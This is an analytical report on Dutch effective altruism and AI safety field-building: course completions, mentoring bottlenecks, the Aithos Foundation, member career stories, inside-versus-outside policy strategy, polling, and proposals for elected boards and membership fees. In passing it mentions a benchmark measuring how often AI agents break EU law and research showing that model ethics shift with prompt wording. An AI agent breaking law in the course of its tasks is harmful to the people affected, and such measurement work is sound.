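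SAIN's free course is open to anyone, with or without a technical background. SAIN reports more than 100 completions over at least nine rounds, now about 60 a year, and wants to reach 250 a year by mid-2027. It plans to do this by teaching the same course in more cities, and is recruiting paid teams to start chapters in Eindhoven, Delft and The Hague. Alignment Ecosystem Development listed groups in Eindhoven and Delft as active in March 2026, so SAIN will need to bring them in or compete with them for students.

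It is hard to tell whether more people are taking such courses than in 2023. The forum's count included 95 completions in the three cities where SAIN now has chapters. If SAIN's total covers the same people, there has been little growth since. But it probably covers a different course, because Müller gives similar numbers for AI Safety, Ethics and Society, whereas the forum counted AI Safety Fundamentals.

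### Which bottlenecks have eased

People who finish a first course now have more ways to continue. In Groningen, AISIG's *Research & Discussion Groups* offered meetings every two weeks with mentors, including PhD-level researchers and professionals. SAIN has since built a Project Hub that matches beginners with PhD-level supervisors, and members have published at NeurIPS and ICLR, two of the main machine learning conferences. One of Müller's projects, EU-Agent-Bench, measures how often AI agents break EU law.

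Mentors remain scarce. Müller lists four supervisors, the most senior an assistant professor. If half of SAIN's 60 yearly graduates wanted a project, each supervisor would have seven or eight of them, or about 31 if SAIN had 250 graduates a year. The forum had also hoped for senior mentors from industry and established academics. SAIN has experienced people on its advisory board, but they advise on strategy rather than supervise students' research every week.

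Organisational capacity has also improved, since SAIN has a national leadership and can pay some of its teachers. It advertised on the effective altruism movement's *Opportunities Board* for a part-time course facilitator in Utrecht at €50,000 to €60,000, presumably the full-time rate. It still relies heavily on students, including its director, so it has to replace leaders as they graduate.

Job opportunities have improved least. A paid post as a facilitator helps the person who gets it, but the work prepares more people to look for jobs. If SAIN quadruples its number of graduates before employers create new posts, competition for existing ones will increase. SAIN says it wants some graduates to take what they have learned back into law, medicine or public administration, which would reduce that competition and might spread knowledge of AI risks.

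The best prospect of new jobs comes from the Dutch government. Nieuws.nl's *Jetten wil ook AI-veiligheidsinstituut in Nederland* (2026) reported in September that prime minister Rob Jetten wants the country to have an AI safety institute. In November, IO+'s *Dutch government charts its own AI course with €120 million* (2026) described an investment programme that includes safety. The programme also covers computing infrastructure and help for small and medium-sized businesses, so only part of the money will pay for safety work. Jetten's support also suggests that the subject is less taboo than it was for the forum's members in 2023. This evidence doesn't show that EAN contributed to either development.

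### Co-working days and Aithos

In 2025 EAN held three AI safety co-working days, with 44 attendances, about 15 per session. Only 9% of attendees, roughly four people, were new to effective altruism. Herbert and de Visscher intended the days to reach outsiders but concluded that they mainly improved coordination among people already in the field.

The newcomer figure is a poor measure of their value for AI safety, because a long-standing effective altruist might be attending a first AI safety event and an experienced researcher might never have heard of effective altruism. It would be more useful to know whether participants went on to work together, found a supervisor or heard about a job. EAN reports strong interest and very positive feedback, but these are weaker evidence than such outcomes.

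The Aithos Foundation, an Amsterdam non-profit that researches AI alignment, is a more tangible result. Herbert and de Visscher trace its origin to a retreat that EAN held in 2024. The foundation's *Meet our team of researchers and experts* lists Daan Henselmans, executive director, and Derck Prinzhorn, researcher, as its executive team. Between November 2025 and February 2026, it published findings that small differences in the wording of a question could change the ethical behaviour of AI models, as could the "temperature", a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. A safety test that uses one wording and one temperature may therefore be misleading.

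The Aithos Foundation's *Aithos to Present Research at PCAIDE 2026 in Paris* (2026) announced three projects for a conference that June. One examines whether an AI system's summary of a medical case changes with the professional status of the person asking for it. Aithos treats disagreement about values as the basis of alignment, whereas EAN's working hypothesis is that the good consists of wellbeing.

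If the founders would not otherwise have met, one retreat led to a research organisation, a large return on a few days' work. But they might have met anyway through a university group or a conference. Either way, they still had to raise money, recruit a team and do the research, so EAN can claim credit for the introduction but not for everything that followed.

### Three career stories

Herbert and de Visscher's review of 2025 includes six anonymised stories about members, three of which involve AI safety. A mathematics graduate completed technical training, found an internship through a WhatsApp group connected to EAN's network and became a full-time AI safety researcher. A marketing professional took EAN's introductory course after a rationality workshop, and within months helped revive a local AI safety group. A computer science graduate volunteered with the group that EAN had incubated,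 heard a talk on working in EU policy at its AI safety retreat, and won a fellowship that led to a research job.

In each story, EAN's support came as several small forms of help, one after another. The computer science graduate also heard from someone who had already made a career in EU policy on AI. The mathematics graduate said he probably would not have changed direction without the office and the community, partly because there were so few junior jobs in the Netherlands. The other two accounts give only the order of events, so a reader cannot tell what would have happened without EAN.

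EAN chose the stories to illustrate a range of paths and states that they are not representative. Among about 750 active members, it could probably find three good examples even if it had made little difference to most people. The stories also leave out anyone who took the same course, attended the same retreat and then failed to find work. Other organisations helped these people too, and the same career would be counted more than once if EAN, the training programmes and the fellowship each recorded it as a success.

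*The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a post by a member of the Coefficient Giving team that funds such programmes, makes a similar argument on a larger scale. It draws partly on conversations with people who now work on AI risk, and concludes that earlier programmes had large and predictable effects on them. Those conversations have the same weakness as EAN's stories when they include only people who entered the field. EAN's blinded interviews also found people moving into AI safety, but had no comparison group.

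EAN could get better evidence by tracking everyone who applies to its AI safety retreats, including those who never become success stories. If it had more suitable applicants than places, it could choose among the borderline ones by lottery and, two years later, compare the work of those who got a place with the work of those who didn't. The numbers at any one retreat would be small, so EAN would have to combine several years of results, and some of those who missed out would find help elsewhere.

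## AI safety's place in effective altruism, and who should steer the movement

### Three views of the relationship

SAIN and DNAIS now teach and connect people who want to work on AI safety, so what a general effective altruism organisation such as EAN should do for the field is less obvious. Most effective altruists who have written about this hold one of three views: the movement should mainly supply people to AI safety, the two should grow apart, or the movement should stay neutral between causes while helping specialised fields get started.

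80,000 Hours, the careers charity that first drew Herbert into the movement, has moved towards the first view. According to its *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, leading companies could plausibly build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work, by 2030, and fairly little work has gone into reducing the risks. In 2025 the charity therefore began putting its new effort into AI, while keeping its older material available. A critic on the EA Forum accused it of declaring the search for the best cause finished. Koehler, who works there, replied that every organisation has to pursue some intermediate goal on the way to doing good. That is a fair defence of specialising, but newcomers who come through 80,000 Hours will now see less of the comparison between causes that Herbert saw.

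*Relationship between EA Community and AI safety*, a forum post, argues that AI safety should expand among AI researchers and effective altruism should expand in other causes, until AI safety is as independent as global health is now. One commenter compared effective altruism to a university, which still matters after its students graduate. Another worried that people who care about global health might leave if the two did not separate. Those people have plenty of other places to go, since the movement spent about $400 million on global health in 2021, less than 1% of the nearly $70 billion spent on development assistance for health worldwide. Some had told the commenter at conferences that they were no longer sure the movement was for them.

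*Why EA Community building*, by a member of CEA's groups team, defends having both general effective altruism groups and AI safety groups. It argues that each kind attracts some talented people whom the other would not, and that a network with broader interests will still be useful if the risks from AI turn out differently from what effective altruists expect. A commenter objected that the post seemed to value general groups mainly as a source of AI safety workers, and asked why anyone who thought that way would keep funding effective altruism. This concern applies even to groups that teach without favouring a cause, since they may depend on funders who do favour one.

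The philosopher William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, has a proposal that fits none of these views. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill (2025) proposes that effective altruists work on the whole transition to a society with AGI, including neglected subjects such as the welfare of AI systems and their power to persuade. This would give the movement work that AI safety organisations are not already doing, but it would also tie the movement more closely to AI.

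Herbert does not appear to have said which view he prefers, but he has come closest when writing about funders. In August 2023 he complained that they mainly looked for career changes motivated by the long-term future, and said he would give more weight to whether the public was moving towards effective altruism. In another comment he wrote that this funding pushes national groups away from global health and animal welfare, and that nobody knows whether the community wants that.

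Herbert's work fits the third view best. EAN runs a general introductory course, but it also holds AI safety retreats, and Herbert backed a separate national body for AI safety. In 2023 he treated marketing the course and a Dutch initiative on existential risk as competing uses of his time, which suggests he did not see recruitment only as a way to find people to work on AI safety.

The draft programme for the 2024 conference in Utrecht, which Herbert posted for comment, also covered a mix of causes. Causes concerned with the long-term future had 45% of the content, and half of that was on AI. At 22.5% of the total, AI was the largest single topic, just ahead of animal welfare at 21%. Entrepreneurship skills had 17%, preventing pandemics and other biological risks 13.5%, and global health about 12%. Research into how to choose between causes had 1%. A commenter, miller-max, suggested raising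 this to 20% because the individual causes already had their own conferences.

### The inside game

Herbert has been more direct about how effective altruists should seek influence over AI policy. In September 2023 Politico, which had already run critical articles about their role in Brussels, published one about their role in British politics. Herbert blamed such coverage partly on the movement's preference for the inside game (advising decision-makers directly) over the outside game (winning public support). He linked this preference to "narrow EA", the strategy of concentrating on a few especially talented or influential people. He accepted that the inside game was cost-effective in the short term, but feared that stories of a covert group would make influential people avoid the movement and so undermine its policies later. He also thought it might simply be wrong to guide society without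 broad participation.

After several days of debate, he reduced the disagreement to four cruxes:

1. Does a focus on the inside game expose the movement to accusations of conspiracy?
2. Could those accusations undermine its work?
3. If it moved some effort to the outside game, would critics label it an uninformed mob and do just as much damage?
4. Is it unquestionably acceptable to try to guide society without broader participation?

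Herbert answered yes to the first two and no to the others.

Daniel Eth, a forum user, thought the article was mostly a product of success. He said that if the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had dismissed the risks of AI, journalists might have written about Silicon Valley accelerationists shaping his plans. He argued that opponents will call a lone campaigner a would-be tyrant, a small group a conspiracy and a large one a mob. Herbert replied that he had seen few reputable publications describe Black Lives Matter or Extinction Rebellion as mobs. Eth pointed out that conservative outlets often do, and that Fox News is among the sources Republicans trust most. Herbert accepted this but thought effective altruism was far from being called one. He suggested adjusting to the criticism, by doing more in public if several articles alleged a conspiracy and less if several described a mob.

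Chris Leong agreed with Herbert about the School for Moral Ambition but disagreed with him here. Leong thought the inside game had been "incredibly successful", and that having the British government take AI alignment seriously far outweighed the harm from a hostile article. He still wanted better media work, books for the public and an effort to keep the subject from becoming partisan. The exchange ended with Herbert asking him what percentage of effort should go to each approach, and they may have differed by only a few percentage points.

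There was some evidence that the reputation was already doing harm. The host of an event Herbert attended in Brussels had asked him to hide that he worked for EAN, fearing that opponents would use the connection. Other forum users had heard of similar caution in Brussels and the United States. These are anecdotes, and the collapse of FTX less than a year earlier could explain the caution just as well as the inside game. Secrecy also makes the problem worse, because if journalists discover that an adviser hid an affiliation, that adviser looks more like a conspirator than one who declared it.

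Unlike the other cruxes, the fourth would remain even if press coverage were good, because if it is wrong to guide society without its participation, it is wrong even when the guidance works. Leong came closest to answering it. He agreed that in an ideal world the movement would save humanity through the outside game, but thought the inside game improved the odds enough to justify using it. How defensible the inside game is also depends on what insiders do. An adviser who openly urges a minister to regulate AI leaves the decision with someone voters can remove, which is easier to defend than quietly settling the policy among experts.

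### Public opinion since 2023

Americans have since become more worried about AI, which gives an outside game a larger potential audience. Quinnipiac found that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* describes a Gallup and Bentley University poll that asked a broader question and found that nearly four in ten thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31% the year before.

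In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, replied that Coxon was right and that Anthropic had no plan yet. The next day Data for Progress published a poll of more than 1,300 likely voters on a bill to pause advanced AI development temporarily and ban superintelligence permanently. According to Common Dreams, 68% supported the bill, including 63% of Republicans. Pollsters almost certainly interviewed the voters before Coxon resigned, so support was already high.

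Herbert wrote in a forum comment that 43% of Americans wanted the government to make AI harms a top priority after the resignation, up from 36% in the same survey two weeks before it. He also reported a "significant partisan gap", with 80% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans concerned about AI. He later conceded that the phrase was too vague, but maintained that the gap had grown. Most of the growth came from Democrats becoming more worried.

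These results support Herbert's position on the third crux, since a campaign that most Republicans might support is hard to dismiss as a left-wing mob. The growing gap is worrying, though, because it is the kind of polarisation Leong wanted to avoid. The polls don't settle the first two cruxes, because they measure opinions of AI, not of the people advising governments about it.

Most people's worries about AI may also differ from those of effective altruists. In the Gallup poll, nearly eight in ten respondents expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and Quinnipiac's respondents feared for jobs and education. Another forum user, joshcmorrison, warned in the 2023 debate that AI policy would lose support if it did not meet the needs of people alive today. An outside game would therefore mean campaigning alongside people who care more about jobs than extinction, and letting them influence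 the demands.

Waiting has risks too. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, published in *Transformer*, discusses a violent attack that it links to writing about AI doom. It suggests such violence may have been foreseeable once a technical community raised the alarm without first building a broad coalition to turn people's anger into political action. PauseAI condemned the attack. An organised movement could give frightened people something peaceful to do, but one violent supporter could also give it the reputation that Herbert considered a distant prospect in 2023.

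### Who speaks for the movement

Herbert also thinks too few people take part in decisions within effective altruism. In 2024 he said he did not yet compare the movement to environmentalism because power was "far, far more centralised". Aaron Gertler, another forum user, considered the movement already broad, since it includes global health charities, AI researchers, animal welfare campaigners and hundreds of local groups. Both can be right, because members work on very different problems while a few organisations control most of the money, the main conferences and the website.

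In November 2025 Herbert noticed that the introductory essay on that website listed new guiding principles. The previous four were prioritisation, impartial altruism, open truthseeking and a collaborative spirit. The new ones were scope sensitivity (caring more about a problem the more individuals it affects), impartiality, scout mindset (trying to see things as they are) and recognition of trade-offs. He objected more to the lack of notice than to the new list. As he understood it, the movement had chosen a set of principles in 2017 through a fairly deliberative process, and CEA had then invited organisations to endorse them.

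Agnes Stenlund replied that she had updated the essay to match the principles CEA already used elsewhere. The list she replaced dated from 2022 and was a variation on the 2017 list, so it had never had the endorsements Herbert described. She also admitted that she had left out the paragraph on collaborative spirit by mistake, and she put it back. Her answer weakens Herbert's historical comparison but strengthens his case for consultation, because forum users caught the error. Herbert still preferred the old list, which had less jargon, and had drafted another that added openness and acting with integrity.

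In an earlier dispute, in June 2024, forum users argued about Manifest, a conference that CEA did not run. Its organisers had invited Richard Hanania, a writer who had made comments that many people considered racist. Herbert wrote that most effective altruists he knew would find it ridiculous to give Hanania a platform, and urged anyone dismayed by the debate to keep using the forum. Owen Cotton-Barratt would not have invited Hanania either, but thought the organisers had the right to choose their speakers and that forum users in general should not weigh in. He added that the argument was giving Hanania publicity. Jason, a frequent commenter, answered that people could criticise the organisers' choice without taking away their right to make it, and that the organisers had invited scrutiny by advertising on the forum.

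Herbert admitted that he had no good evidence of what most members thought. Oliver Habryka, who had the opposite impression, was also relying on people he had talked to. In survey data, 69% of those who had posted or commented on the forum placed themselves on the left or centre-left, only modestly fewer than the roughly 73% of those who had not. Without an agreed way to consult members, each side could claim that most members silently agreed with it.

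### Elected boards

Herbert's remedy is to let members elect the people in charge. In the comments on Chu's *Debate Poll* (2025), he outlined a system in which members of each national organisation would pay a small fee, perhaps complete a course, and elect a board. The national organisations would then send delegates to an international assembly, which would elect CEA's board. He had "low confidence" in the idea but wanted people to investigate it.

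Herbert and Bækkelie (2025) give EA Norway as a working example in *Don't Panic About Democracy in EA*. The organisation has 300 paying members, a budget of about €320,000 and the equivalent of 3.25 full-time staff. Its members meet once a year to question the leadership, vote on proposals and elect the board, which supervises a general secretary. They also elect two people who hear complaints from anyone in confidence. Herbert and Bækkelie argue that EA Norway's steady funding and record of helping members with careers and donations count against the fear that democracy slows an organisation or distracts it from its mission.

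Patrick Gruban, a former co-director of the similarly organised EA Germany, was not convinced. He said its assembly had taken more work than running a charity without members, yet members had contributed little to major decisions. He also feared that a membership organisation would struggle to shut down when its members' money could do more good elsewhere. Jason questioned the evidence from funding, since a small country may have room for only one such organisation, and donors might support it however it chose its board. Charlotte Darnell had watched members of another charity vote on matters they barely understood.

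Herbert replied that the post claimed only that democracy need not cause panic, and that EA Germany might be a case where it worked less well. He answered Darnell by citing an analysis of 305 cases of environmental decision-making, which found that participation generally led to better environmental standards, especially when participants had real power. This is useful evidence that ordinary participants don't always make decisions worse. But people affected by a local environmental decision can often take part in it, whereas the main beneficiaries of effective altruism are poor people abroad, animals and future generations, none of whom would have a vote in EA Norway.

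Other objections concern who should vote. Neel Nanda saw no reasonable way to choose the electorate. In a comment on *The EA community does not own its donors' money*, Dustin Moskovitz, the co-founder of Asana whose fortune funds much of the movement, called defining the "EA community" a "complete non-starter". Jason replied that ordinary clubs manage it. The US Chess Federation, for example, admits anyone who pays and doesn't worry that draughts players will take it over. But a chess club has little that outsiders would want, and Jason acknowledged that the problem is harder for organisations that give away large sums.

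CEA now includes EA Funds, which evaluates grants to national groups. Under Herbert's plan, delegates from EAN would help elect the board that oversees decisions about EAN's own grant. He regards democratic grantmaking as more experimental than democratic community building, so he might accept separating the two.

John Huang proposed having a panel of members, drawn by lot, choose the leader. Ten panellists could each spend 20 hours on the decision, which is the same total time as 100 voters spending two hours each, and they would learn far more about the candidates. This would address Darnell's worry about uninformed voters, though someone would still have to decide who is eligible for the draw.

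Herbert's own main worry is that democracy would make the movement slower to change direction. In a forum comment he wrote that a more democratic movement would probably have taken much longer to shift from global health towards the long-term future, or might never have done so. If that shift was right, he thought, the delay would have been a disaster. Elections would also give members more say over how much the movement works on AI safety, and they might choose to do less.

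EAN does not elect its board this way. *EA Netherlands is recruiting up to two board members* invites people to apply through a form, including those who live outside the Netherlands. Herbert has said in a personal capacity that he likes the idea of making EAN a membership association. Testing his proposal there would carry less risk than testing it at CEA.

### Membership fees

An elected board still has limited independence if someone else pays for everything. Herbert has pointed out that Amnesty International's national sections help fund its international work and have a formal say in how the organisation is run. In effective altruism, national groups mostly receive funding instead of providing it, so they have few alternatives if Coefficient Giving changes its priorities.

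In May 2025 Herbert suggested membership fees as a partial solution. His example was the Dutch mountaineering association, whose 80,000 members pay roughly €4 million a year, or €50 each. These fees make up about 70% of its income.

Jason objected that members expect services. He said the movement already spent far more than €50 on each person involved, so extra members might cost at least as much as they paid. Herbert answered that he was thinking of a cheaper kind of supporter, who would get a newsletter and access to some events. He estimated that each would cost €10 to €20, leaving €30 to €40 of the €50 they would pay.

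EAN would need about 5,600 supporters paying €35 each to cover its €197,000 operating budget, more than seven times the number of people active in the Dutch community. If all 750 active people joined, they would contribute about €26,000, or 13% of the budget. If the Netherlands had as many paying members per head as Norway, it would have just under 1,000, and their fees would cover about 17%. Reaching 5,600 would mean signing up between 2% and 6% of everyone in the country who has genuinely heard of effective altruism.

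EA Norway is too small to run on modest membership fees. Each of its 300 members would have to pay more than €1,000 a year to fund its whole budget. According to one forum user, fees between about 2018 and 2021 roughly covered the cost of the annual assembly, where members vote, while most of the organisation's money came from a CEA grant.

Jason doubted that a cheap membership would attract many people, since mountaineers get more for their money. Herbert thought Jason was overestimating the mountaineers' benefits, which include a magazine, group insurance and discounts on mountain huts, while most trips and courses cost extra. He proposed similar perks for effective altruists, such as early or cheaper access to conferences and the right to take advanced courses. Jason replied that this would make people pay for deeper involvement when the movement was trying to draw them in. Many people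 discover effective altruism in their twenties and have little money, and if EAN exempted them, other members might resent paying.

Herbert agreed that introductory courses, career advice and some events should stay free, and that membership should be optional. This answers the objection about access but gives people fewer reasons to join. Without the huts and the insurance, EAN would in effect be looking for 5,600 people willing to make a small donation every year.
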